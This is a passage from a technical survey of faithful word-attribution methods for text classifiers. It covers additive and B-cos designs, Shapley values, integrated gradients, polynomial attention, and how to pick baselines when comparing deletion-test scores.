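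The network classified about as well as an ordinary one. On film reviews, deleting the top-ranked tokens lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.851 on average, compared with 0.827 for a Shapley-value method that needs hundreds of runs per text and 0.210 for a selector and predictor. But the training rewards the same kind of deletion this test uses, and the classifier never learned to handle altered texts, so planted tokens would be a better test. The masks and the classification also share an encoder, so training the masks can still change the classifier indirectly.

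RTP's larger drawback is that it doesn't guarantee that unselected tokens are excluded, because the classifier reads every token and the mask is a prediction about which ones it used. RTP therefore belongs with the trained soft weights of the previous section, even though its masks look like rationales.

### Masks for a frozen classifier

If the classifier must stay unchanged, one can train a separate network to mask its input. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) adds such a network, the explainer, to a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. For each token and class, the explainer outputs a value between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by the token's embedding. The four training losses favour masks that let the classifier still predict the correct label, leave it as uncertain as possible when inverted, cover neither too little nor too much of the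 text, and give neighbouring tokens similar values.

The researchers tested the method on DNA, not ordinary text. Their classifier reads 1,500 letters of DNA as 250 tokens and predicts the organism's group at three levels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies.

| Input | Superkingdom (4 classes) | Phylum (55) | Genus (1,878) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
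| Soft mask | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
| Opposite of the soft mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |

The soft masks hardly changed the accuracy, but they hid little. Their average value was 0.73, and 67% of the values were above 0.5. Rounding the masks lowered accuracy by more than 20 points at every level, so the classifier depends on tokens that a binary highlight would show as deleted. Many transformers also rescale vectors inside each layer, which can undo much of the effect of multiplying an embedding by 0.25. Blending each embedding towards an uninformative one, as RTP does, avoids that problem.

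Once trained, the explainer is much faster than LIME. Training took almost 16 hours, but the explainer then produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME needed an average of 26 seconds per sequence at each level.

Freezing the classifier keeps its decisions unchanged, which matters if a company has already approved it or cannot retrain it. But the classifier still reads the full text, so it may use tokens outside the highlighted passage, and the passage alone may not be enough to produce the same answer. For each text, the builder can run the classifier on only the highlighted tokens and withhold the explanation if the class changes. This check gives the classifier texts with gaps, and training it to handle them would mean changing the classifier.

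## How to build a classifier whose word contributions add up to its output

A selection shows which words the predictor read, but not how much each word counted or which class it supported. An additive classifier should give each word a signed contribution, with the contributions adding up exactly to its output score.

### A prediction added up by hand

The simplest additive classifier is the old word-count model, whose score is a constant plus the weights of the words in the text. With invented weights, the review "not a waste of time" scores as follows:

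| | Constant | not | a | waste | of | time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −2.0 |

A score of −2.0 means a probability of 0.12 that the review is positive. The prediction is wrong, but the explanation is perfectly faithful. Deleting "waste" raises the score by exactly 1.5, and deleting both "not" and "waste" raises it by 2.3. If the tester measures the score instead of the probability, infidelity is zero for every set of deletions.

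Each word's contribution depends only on that word. This makes the contributions faithful, but it also causes the error, because "not" cannot change what "waste" contributes.

### What attention changes

Pooling attention also computes a sum. In the running example, the score of 1.33 was the sum of a_i × (w · h_i) over the five positions. But a position's contribution no longer predicts how much the score changes when a tester removes that position, even if the other vectors stay the same. The weights must add up to 1, so removing one position raises the weights of all the others.

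| Removed position | Its contribution | Actual fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0.11 | −0.23 |
| a | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| waste | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| time | 0.04 | −0.16 |

"Not" contributes +0.11, yet removing it raises the score from 1.33 to 1.56. The actual fall is

a_i × (w · h_i − score of the remaining positions)

so removing a position lowers the score only if its value, w · h_i, is higher than the weighted average of the rest. Each word's effect therefore depends on all the others, before any encoder has mixed them.

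### Why transformers do not learn to add

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that averaging prevents a transformer from representing an additive model. The proof uses texts that repeat a single word. If an additive model gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5, each extra copy of the word must raise the score by 1.5. But attention takes a weighted average, and the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are, so the transformer gives all these texts the same score. More layers don't help, because each layer again receives identical vectors. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

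The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. A network could in principle use them to work out the length of the text and undo the averaging. It could also infer the length from a fixed [CLS] token, whose share of the attention shrinks as the text gets longer. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to do this for every text. They also trained unmodified transformers on artificial texts made from ten words, with labels sampled according to the sum of known word weights. When they repeated the word "perfect", the transformers' scores stayed almost constant, while the scores of simple fully connected networks followed the sum well.

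Their alternative description of a transformer, SLALOM (softmax-linked additive log odds model), gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s:

log-odds = Σ α_i v_i, with α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

This classifier uses pooling attention without an encoder, and gives each token a value and an importance. The value is the score of a text that contains only that token, and the importance determines how much the token counts relative to others. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

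SLALOM is a post-hoc method that finds the two numbers by running the finished classifier on either random pairs of tokens or copies of the text with some tokens removed. Using random pairs is fast, but using copies with tokens removed predicts the effect of removals better. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the closest competing method. To rank tokens, they also combine the two numbers into one score, v × exp(s). This score ranks tokens by their contributions to the sum, so in the running example it would still count "not" as support for the positive class.

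SLALOM cannot describe every combination of words, because its output is a weighted average of the words' values, which always lies between the smallest and the largest. For example, if a classifier gives log-odds of −0.5 to "not", −2.0 to "bad" and +1.0 to "not bad", no choice of values and importances can match all three.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the score among the words even when they change each other's effects. It adds the words to an empty text one at a time, records how much the score changes when each word arrives, and averages over all possible orders. If F(S) is the score of the text that keeps only the words in S, the Shapley value of word i among n words is

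φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)], summed over all sets S without i

Suppose the empty text scores 0 in the "not bad" example. Adding "not" changes the score by −0.5 if the text is empty and by +3.0 if "bad" is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. Adding "bad" changes the score by −2.0 if the text is empty and by +1.5 if "not" is already there, which averages to −0.25. The two values add up to 1.0, the difference between the scores of the full text and the empty one.

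*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP method, shows that six earlier explanation methods all describe a prediction as a sum of contributions. It uses game theory to show that only one set of contributions meets certain conditions, such as giving equal shares to interchangeable words and nothing to a word that never changes the score. Calculating these contributions for a text of n words takes 2^n runs of the classifier, or about a million for 20 words. It also requires running the classifier on texts with words missing, so SHAP has the same validity problem as other deletion methods.

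One number per word also hides how the words interact. In the example, "not" alone counts −0.5, "bad" alone counts −2.0, and having both adds another 3.5. The Shapley value gives half of that 3.5 to each word. Showing the pair's contribution separately is more informative and may be enough for short texts. Brom and Weigang split each text into at most eight pieces and ran the typed decision model Laya on every combination of them. A fit with one number for each piece and each pair accounted for a median of 86 to 93% of the variation in the scores.

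### A sum over positions is not a sum over words

Brom and Weigang also gave Laya an additive output layer. The contribution of text position t to option j is

e_tj = LN(h_t)ᵀ U Vᵀ LN(m_j)

where h_t is the encoder's vector at that position, m_j is a vector for the option computed with an empty text, and LN puts each vector on a standard scale. Training sets the matrices U and V. The score of an option is a constant plus the sum of its contributions, without a softmax over the positions, so the sum is exact.

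The contributions nevertheless did not show how much each word mattered to the classifier. On 770 Portuguese texts of at least five pieces, their average rank correlation with the same classifier's exact Shapley values was 0.024. This is no better than chance, since it falls below 0.035, the level that random shuffling would exceed in only 1% of cases. In the median text, 69% of the evidence was on special tokens and the final separator rather than on words. With Laya's ordinary output layer, SLALOM reached a correlation of 0.840 with that classifier's Shapley values, and leave-one-out reached 0.567.

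The reason is that the layer adds up positions after the encoder has mixed the words. Suppose two classifiers with additive layers give the same score to every text, including 1.0 for "not bad", but have different encoders:

| Position | Contribution in classifier A | Contribution in classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| not | 1.25 | 0.0 |
| bad | −0.25 | 0.1 |
| [SEP] | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

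Shapley values depend only on a classifier's outputs, so each word has the same value in A and B. The position contributions happen to match these values in A but not in B, where the encoder has gathered most of the evidence at the separator. In both classifiers the contributions add up exactly to the output, and both are equally accurate, so ordinary training does not favor A.

The layer computes F(x) = b + Σ g(h_t(x)), a sum over positions t in which every vector h_t depends on the whole text x. Deleting a word can therefore change every term, whereas it would change only one term in a sum over words, F(x) = b + Σ g(x_t).

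Poor training might explain some of the failure, since the additive layer didn't fit even its training data well. Brom and Weigang therefore tried a version that adds a remainder from the ordinary output layer and penalises its size:

penalty = λ × mean of r_j²

where r_j is the remainder for option j. A larger λ makes the decision depend more on the additive part. At λ = 0.01 the remainder carried nearly the whole decision, while at λ = 1 the additive part accounted for over 99% of the variation between options. The accuracy cost at λ = 1 was about 4 points instead of 30, yet the correlation with the Shapley values reached only 0.226 and 58% of the evidence still lay outside the words. Poor training is therefore not the main problem. A builder could leave the special tokens out of the sum, but the encoder might then gather the evidence at a comma or an unrelated word.

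### Encoding each part separately

Contributions belong to parts of the text if the encoder cannot mix those parts. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, use this idea for hospital notes, which have sections such as the patient's medical history and physical exam. Their classifier, CALM, runs the same language model on each of the M sections separately and gives each section its own score for every class:

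z = b + (1/M) × Σ ℓ_i

The score ℓ_i depends only on section i, so setting it to zero changes the total by exactly ℓ_i / M, provided M stays fixed. If a tester instead deletes the section and averages over the remaining ones, their contributions are rescaled, which is the same problem that normalised weights have.

CALM explains which section mattered, not which words within it. If a builder split the text all the way down to single words, the classifier would lose word order and could not handle "not bad". An extension, CALM², restores some of the lost interactions by adding scores for pairs of sections:

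z = ((1 − β)/M) × Σ ℓ_i + β × (average of ℓ_ij over all pairs)

Here ℓ_ij depends only on sections i and j, and β sets how much the pairs count. Pairs can capture, for example, a laboratory value that is normal by itself but worrying for a patient of a certain age. To limit computation, K and colleagues encode each section once and compute the pair scores from the resulting vectors.

Sentences may be a reasonable unit for film reviews, because "not" and "waste" usually appear in the same sentence. The classifier would still miss connections between sentences unless the builder added pairs of sentences. K and colleagues report that performance on hospital notes was comparable to ordinary fine-tuning, but reviews might depend more on such connections.

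### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients let the encoder mix the words and trace the output back to the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from an uninformative baseline x′, such as embeddings filled with zeros, and move in a straight line to the real input x. The contribution of input element i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα, for α from 0 to 1

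A word's contribution is the sum of the contributions of its embedding's elements. The words' contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral using 20 to 300 gradients along the path, so the sum is usually slightly off.

Shapley values are complete too, but they can divide the same output differently from integrated gradients. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, one rising from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole change to the input that reaches 1, because it is the smaller one throughout the path. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective. Completeness alone is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, since many different sets of contributions have the same sum.

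### Polynomial attention

Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026), in *Reading Why*, designed a transformer for which a program can compute integrated gradients exactly. They published it in November 2026. The design comes from optics and quantum computing, but the exact sum needs no special hardware. It depends on replacing the usual non-linear steps with multiplications:

1. The attention weight is a squared overlap between query and key, divided by the total for the row: w_ij = |⟨q_i|k_j⟩|² / Σ |⟨q_i|k_j′⟩|², summed over all j′.
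2. The feed-forward layer applies two linear maps to each vector and multiplies the results element by element.
3. The output layer produces 256 numbers and assigns each one to a class. A class's probability is its share of their total squared size.

Each word also has an amplitude a_t, which scales its vector and can fall to zero. The model divides in several places, including when it computes the attention weights and the output probabilities. For the explanation, Tongloy and colleagues fix each denominator at its value for the actual text, which leaves a polynomial in the amplitudes.

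The degree of that polynomial determines how much work an exact calculation takes. An overlap has degree 2, squaring it gives 4, and multiplying by a value vector gives 5. The feed-forward layer doubles this to 10. A second block of the same kind brings the degree to 100, and squaring at the output gives 200. The gradient along the path then has degree 199. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which takes a weighted average at specially chosen points, uses m points to integrate a polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly, so 100 points are enough for this gradient.

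The contributions then satisfy

Σ e_t = P − b

where P is the probability of the class and b is its no-information share, the fraction of the 256 output numbers that belong to it. With three classes, b is about 0.33. If the predicted class has a probability of 0.90, the words' contributions add up to 0.57. On 1,000 test texts, the error was never larger than about 10⁻¹³. For an ordinary softmax transformer, 4,096 points still left gaps of up to 0.03 on 200 texts. The no-information share is a feature of the design and not the model's answer to an empty text.

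Mixing matters less here than in Laya's additive layer because the contributions belong to the input words. In three training runs, the separator received 7 to 12% of the total evidence by absolute value. It still ranked first in 21% of texts in one run, so special tokens remain part of the explanation.

If the denominators are held fixed, a word's contribution may not match the effect of deleting it. In the running example, holding the softmax denominator fixed would give "not" its contribution of +0.11, although removing "not" raises the score once the weights adjust. Likewise, the polynomial equals the classifier's output on the full text but not on the text with a word deleted. Tongloy and colleagues also computed integrated gradients with the denominators changing along the path. The median rank correlation between the explanations with fixed and changing denominators was only 0.21 to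 0.36, so the ranking of words depends heavily on whether the denominators are held fixed.

They note that exact contributions add up to the output but don't give the best ranking of words. Leave-one-out, for instance, is better at finding a word whose deletion changes the answer. A single gradient, taken with the denominators held fixed and multiplied by the amplitude, ranks the words almost as the full integral does, with a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. The other 99 gradients mainly make the sum exact.

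The guarantee also requires far more computation in deeper models. It needs 10 points for one block, 100 for two and 10,000 for four, so a 12-block model would need a trillion. Fewer points may be enough in practice, since 30 gave nearly the same result as 400 on ten texts, but the builder would then have to check that the word contributions add up to the output instead of relying on the proof.

### B-cos language models

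B-cos models are more practical for a builder who wants to start from a pretrained encoder. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, begin with the fact that a typical neural network computes, at least approximately,

f(x) = W(x) x + b(x)

where the matrix W(x) and the constant b(x) both change with the input. The part b(x) belongs to no particular word. B-cos models remove all the constants from the network, so that the output is exactly W(x) x. The contribution of a token is its embedding multiplied by the corresponding part of W(x), and the contributions add up to the score of the predicted class.

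The design also replaces each linear unit wᵀx with

ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The added factor weakens the response to inputs that point in a different direction from the unit's weights. With B = 1.5, a cosine of 0.9 gives a factor of 0.95 and a cosine of 0.3 gives 0.55. With B = 2.5, the factors are 0.85 and 0.16. Training therefore favours weights that align closely with useful patterns, which should leave less noise in the explanation.

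To convert BERT, Wang and colleagues removed the constants and the activation functions in the output layers, replaced the linear layers with B-cos layers that start from the same weights, and fine-tuned the model on the task. They tested the explanations by masking tokens and by joining texts of different classes, much like the mosaics described earlier. The table compares these explanations with the best result in each column from up to six post-hoc methods. All scores are percentages, and higher is better.

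| Dataset and test | B-cos explanation | Best post-hoc method, same B-cos model | Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, comprehensiveness | 64.2 | 58.0 | 52.2 |
| IMDB, comprehensiveness | 75.3 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| HateXplain, comprehensiveness | 59.7 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| AG News, joined texts | 87.9 | 79.3 | 84.5 |
| IMDB, joined texts | 70.3 | 60.0 | 71.3 |
| HateXplain, joined texts | 77.6 | 65.0 | 67.2 |

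Wang and colleagues emphasise the average lead of 14.6 points in comprehensiveness over ordinary BERT, but that compares two different classifiers. On the same B-cos model, the average lead is about 9 points. The average fall of 75 points on IMDB is also implausibly large for a two-class task, so the deletion test may be invalid there. The joined texts are better evidence because they require no masking. On these texts, the B-cos explanations beat every post-hoc method applied to the same model, though on IMDB one post-hoc method did slightly better when applied to ordinary BERT.

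When words interact, the same output can have more than one exact linear form W(x) x, and each form divides credit between the words differently. For example, x_1 x_2 equals W(x) x when W(x) = [x_2, 0], which gives all the credit to the first input, and when W(x) = [0, x_1], which gives it all to the second. The architecture determines which form the explanation uses. In a transformer, the attention weights become part of W(x), so if "not" affects the output only by changing how much attention "bad" receives, that effect appears in the contribution of "bad".

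On HateXplain, accuracy and comprehensiveness were highest at moderate values of B, and Wang and colleagues use 1.5. With B = 2.5, the model assigned larger contributions to [CLS] and [SEP] and relied more on shortcuts. It labelled 73.5% of the texts containing the word "black" as hateful or offensive, compared with 52.9% for ordinary BERT and 49.0% in the test labels. Anyone converting a model should therefore compare several values of B using planted tokens, and train on masked text before relying on any deletion score.

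## Which baselines to compare against

A deletion score is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the classifier and the texts as well as on the explanation. Comparing it with baselines shows whether it is high or low. Different baselines help answer four separate questions, and the same score can look strong against one baseline and ordinary against another.

| Question | Baselines |
|---|---|
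| Is the ranking better than nothing? | Random order, random rationales of equal length, word position, word rarity |
| Is it better than a free method? | Raw attention, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME |
| How good could any ranking be? | Leave-one-out, beam search |
| Does the task need this architecture? | A bag of embeddings |

Tongloy and colleagues tested most of these baselines on one task. They trained their polynomial transformer, whose word contributions add up exactly to the output, on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Deleting the word with the largest contribution changed the model's answer in 44% of 1,000 test pairs. The table compares this result with those for other ways of ranking words and for two other classifiers, an ordinary softmax transformer and a bag of embeddings, which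 ignores word order.

| Word deleted | Polynomial transformer | Softmax transformer | Bag of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word by exact contribution | 44% | – | – |
| By gradient × input | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| By integrated gradients | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| By attention | 31% | 34% | – |
| By attention × gradient | 38% | 40% | – |
| By leave-one-out | 53% | 55% | 61% |
| Random word | 6% | 5% | 9% |

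### Rankings that use no model

Deleting a word chosen by the exact contributions changed the answer in 44% of pairs, compared with 6% for a random word, so the effect is clearly real. A random word is an easy baseline to beat, though, because most words in a sentence hardly affect the answer. A harder baseline is to delete the rarest content word of the second sentence. This requires only a list of word frequencies, and it changed the answer in 21 to 24% of pairs, about half as often as the exact contributions did.

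Rules like this are more of a problem for claims about plausibility. The annotators of e-SNLI highlighted about one word in three. For each sentence pair, Tongloy and colleagues took as many top-ranked tokens as the annotators had highlighted and computed the share that matched. The exact contributions scored 0.520, compared with 0.354 expected by chance. Ranking the tokens from last to first scored higher, at 0.585, as did ranking the rarest words of the second sentence first, at 0.582. The best ranking from any of the models scored about 0.55.

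Annotators mostly marked late, rare words in the second sentence, so any ranking that favours such words agrees with them. Deleting the last token changed the answer in only 6 to 8% of pairs, hardly more than deleting a random one. Anyone who reports agreement with human highlights should therefore also report how well rankings by word position and word rarity agree with those highlights on the same texts.

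For rationales, the random baseline should match the explanation in both length and shape, since deleting five neighbouring words damages a text differently from deleting five scattered ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. For each kind, it draws random explanations with the same average number of tokens as the real ones.

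### Preferences that appear without any evidence

Position and word choice can also distort explanation methods. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tests this on data with no pattern to learn. The researchers generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, labelled them at random, and fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on them, with ten random seeds each. The classifiers performed at chance level, as expected. Over many texts, an unbiased explanation method should therefore give each position its highest score about equally often.

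The researchers measured the distance from that even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for full stops and commas:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |

The plain gradient was the most position-biased of six methods in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. With ModernBERT, it strongly favoured the first token. Some methods also preferred particular tokens. When every sequence contained the same set of different punctuation marks, the plain gradient with ModernBERT had a distance of 0.56 from an even spread over the marks. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal these biases. Both were close to zero for every method, because deleting a token hardly changes the output of a classifier that has learned nothing.

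Part of the bias may come from the classifiers, since all ten runs start from the same pretrained weights and may inherit the same bias. But the methods gave different results on the same classifiers, so at least some of the methods add bias themselves.

The bias was much weaker when the text contained clear evidence for its class. In a second experiment, classifiers had to recognise text about causes and effects, and each input joined three sentences of the same class in all six possible orders. If one sentence carries the strongest signal, it appears equally often in first, second and third place, so the top token should too. The classifiers reached an F1 above 0.98, and the top tokens in most explanations were spread fairly evenly across the three positions, though those for BERT leaned slightly towards the last sentence. This fits the earlier planted-token tests, in which the gradient's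 length identified nearly all the decisive tokens in BERT. Position bias therefore seems most dangerous for texts with weak evidence, because a heat map highlights some tokens even then.

Someone building a new layer can check it by training it once on shuffled labels and counting how often its top token falls in each position, and by reordering the sentences in real texts.

### Rankings that come free with the classifier

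Tongloy and colleagues' exact contributions change the answer in 43.5% of pairs, compared with 43.2% for gradient × input. The exact contributions take 100 gradient computations, while gradient × input takes one backward pass on the same classifier. If Tongloy and colleagues had compared their method only with attention, they could have reported a lead of 13 points without showing that a much simpler method does almost as well.

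The exact contributions are more useful for showing which words did not matter than for finding the one that did. Deleting the five lowest-ranked tokens changed the answer in 1.2% of pairs, compared with 5.5% for gradient × input, 8.7% for attention and about 20% for random tokens. The fact that the contributions add up exactly to the output is not an advantage in such a comparison because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, a method built to do this passes that test trivially.

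The strongest method that needs no new layer differs between classifiers. Gradient × input nearly matches the exact contributions on the polynomial transformer, but it does worst of all the non-random rankings on the softmax transformer, flipping only 14% of its answers. A new layer that flipped 30% of the softmax transformer's answers would look excellent compared with gradient × input but poor compared with attention × gradient. Madsen and colleagues likewise conclude from their retraining experiments that no method can be recommended in general, because faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. It makes sense to run several existing methods on validation texts, pick the best, and compare the new layer with it on the test texts.

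### The best score any ranking could reach

A flip rate of 100% is usually impossible, because many predictions don't change when any single word is deleted. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves that leave-one-out gives the best possible flip rate for the top word. If deleting some word changes the answer, then so does deleting the word that lowers the original answer's probability most. This is guaranteed only with two classes. With three, deleting that word may split the lost probability between the other two classes and leave the original answer in front, while deleting another word lowers the probability less but changes the answer because only one class gains. This hardly matters on e-SNLI, where leave-one-out's flip rate came within 0.3 points of the share of pairs that some single deletion changes.

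For the polynomial transformer, the ceiling is therefore about 53%. Random order gives the floor, so a convenient way to read any flip rate is

share of the possible gain = (flip rate − random) / (leave-one-out − random)

The exact contributions achieve (44 − 6) / (53 − 6) = 81% of the possible gain, and attention achieves 53%. Some of the remaining gap comes from tokens that aren't words. When the separator or a punctuation mark ranked first by exact contribution, deleting it changed the answer in 11 to 18% of cases, compared with about half when a word ranked first.

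Leave-one-out is the ceiling only when the tester deletes a single word. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Deleting any one of the three adjectives changes little, so leave-one-out gives all three low scores. LIME deletes many words at a time, so it can detect that the adjectives matter together. The next table shows average comprehensiveness over all lengths for a RoBERTa classifier on film-review sentences. The last column applies the formula above, with beam search as the ceiling.

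| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0% |
| Gradient, by length | 0.327 | 21% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 59% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 75% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 89% |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 100% |

Beam search builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. Here it searched for the ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its score is therefore a good ceiling for this test, but its ranking is not necessarily the best explanation. The classifier also had no special training on texts with gaps. Even so, the table sets a high standard for a new layer. LIME scores 0.682, so beating only the gradient and leave-one-out does not show that a new layer is needed.

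### A simpler classifier

A simpler classifier can show whether the architecture is responsible for the explanation's quality, which the baselines so far can't do because they leave the classifier as it is. The bag of embeddings in Tongloy and colleagues' study averages the word vectors of each sentence in a pair to get u and v, then passes u, v, their elementwise product and their absolute difference to one hidden layer. It has no attention and ignores word order, yet it is about as accurate as the polynomial transformer. Its gradient × input changes the answer in 42.5% of pairs.

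A flip rate of 44% doesn't require a transformer. But the bag of embeddings is also easier to flip, with a random rate of 9% and a ceiling of 61%. Its gradient × input achieves 65% of the possible gain over random, while the polynomial transformer's exact contributions achieve 81%. The bag's five lowest-ranked tokens also matter more than the polynomial transformer's, changing the answer in 5.8% of pairs. The polynomial transformer's ranking is therefore better relative to what its own classifier allows, but no better at finding a word that changes the answer.

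Changing one component at a time can show what produces the remaining advantage. Tongloy and colleagues built a second polynomial transformer without the optical restrictions, and its contributions flipped 45% of answers. When they replaced the multiplications in its feed-forward layers with GELU, a standard activation function, accuracy fell by less than two points but the flip rate fell to 27%. That is fairly good evidence that the polynomial form helps the explanation. Replacing the attention with softmax lowered the flip rate to 15%, but the researchers rightly don't draw a conclusion about softmax from this, because the variant also lost 13 points of accuracy and nobody had tuned the learning rate for it.

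### Attention-based rankings on four review datasets

*Contrast-CAT*, a larger comparison, shows what can go wrong without these baselines. It tests twelve ways of ranking tokens in BERT classifiers for Amazon, Yelp, SST-2 and IMDB reviews. Its own method compares a token's internal vectors with those from texts of another class, then multiplies the difference by gradients and attention. The test deletes the top 10 to 90% of tokens and scores each method by the area under the curve of the fall in probability, so higher is better.

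| Ranking | Amazon | Yelp | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Rollout | 0.327 | 0.282 | 0.329 | 0.339 |
| TIS (masks groups of tokens) | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Attention × gradient, reversed | 0.707 | 0.660 | 0.681 | 0.709 |

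The Contrast-CAT paper reports an average score 1.3 times that of the second-best method, but its comparison doesn't include a random order, leave-one-out, LIME or integrated gradients. A random baseline would have drawn attention to the very low scores for attention × gradient, which are probably far below chance. That would mean its ranking contains information, but in the wrong order.

The last row comes from the paper's own results for deleting the lowest-ranked tokens first, which is equivalent to reversing the ranking. With the ranking reversed, attention × gradient beats Contrast-CAT on two of the four datasets and averages 0.689, compared with 0.696 for Contrast-CAT. It still trails on AG News, 0.379 to 0.434. The most likely explanation is that the baseline's scores had the wrong sign. Attention × gradient was also the best ranking after leave-one-out for Tongloy and colleagues'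 softmax transformer, so a strong result for it would not be surprising.

Contrast-CAT has another advantage over the other methods. It computes 30 candidate rankings for each text, runs a deletion test on each, and averages only those that score at least one standard deviation above the mean. Without this filter, its average falls from 0.696 to 0.556, slightly above the 0.534 for TIS. A fair comparison would give the other methods a similar filter or include beam search, which also uses the deletion test to find its ranking.

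### Errors that flatter a new layer

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that compare raw deletion scores from different classifiers. Several of these studies are about training methods meant to make models more interpretable. On AG News, the correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.90 when they ranked explanation methods but only 0.25 when they ranked models. They recommend normalising the scores even when two models differ only in their random seed.

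Each classifier needs at least its own random-deletion baseline. In Tongloy and colleagues' study, deleting the top one to five words lowered the probability by an average of 0.446 for the polynomial transformer and 0.321 for the softmax one. Random deletion lowered it by 0.073 and 0.059, so the polynomial transformer is somewhat more sensitive to any deletion. Subtracting these baselines shrinks its lead only a little. The probability scale affects the comparison more. Earlier versions of the paper used a different formula to convert the polynomial transformer's output to probabilities, which raised its scores by about two fifths but left the flip rates almost unchanged. Both classifiers therefore need comparable probabilities, and flip rates are a useful check.

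The baselines also need to be tested with the same kind of deletion. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that masking and replacing tokens can give different results. When Tongloy and colleagues delete a word from the polynomial transformer, they scale up the remaining ones. Applying this rescaling with no word deleted changed probabilities by up to 0.048.

Unequal rationale lengths distort the comparison too. A longer rationale usually has better comprehensiveness and sufficiency because it contains more of the text. Length also affects agreement with human highlights. If annotators highlight a third of the words, a random third has an average precision and recall of 1/3, so its F1 is about 0.33. Highlighting every word has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, which raises F1 to 0.50. Mihaila compared ExpNet with other methods at unequal lengths, so some of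 ExpNet's lead may come from that. Cutting every ranking to the number of tokens that the new layer selects for that text avoids this problem, as does averaging over the same fixed lengths for all methods.

Untuned baselines are harder to spot because their results look ordinary. Default settings are a common example, and the reversed attention × gradient ranking is an extreme one. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which uses a language model to write fluent variants of a text instead of deleting words, compares its method with LIME at default settings. LIME's scores depend on how many altered texts it samples, and *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) notes that the scores vary noticeably between runs unless the sample is large. A tester should increase the number of samples until the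 ranking stops changing, try ranking by both gradient length and gradient × input, and check that no baseline scores below random.

A baseline that is a trained classifier should get the same search over training settings as the new classifier. Tongloy and colleagues call their softmax transformer lightly tuned. They tried four learning rates on a single seed and note that longer training might still have improved it.

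A single seed can create or hide a lead. The polynomial transformer's flip rate ranged from 41 to 47% over three training runs. In the lowest run, it was level with attention × gradient on the softmax transformer, at about 41%. The average lead is 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 7 when the researchers resample both the runs and the texts. Resampling only the texts gives intervals that are too narrow because it ignores the variation between runs. Three runs are also very few for estimating that variation, and five or more would be safer.

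Methods that use random sampling need repeated runs even when the classifier is already trained. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) average results over three seeds for LIME and Kernel SHAP, a sampling version of SHAP. They use the same five lengths throughout, from 10 to 50% of the tokens.

### Toolkits

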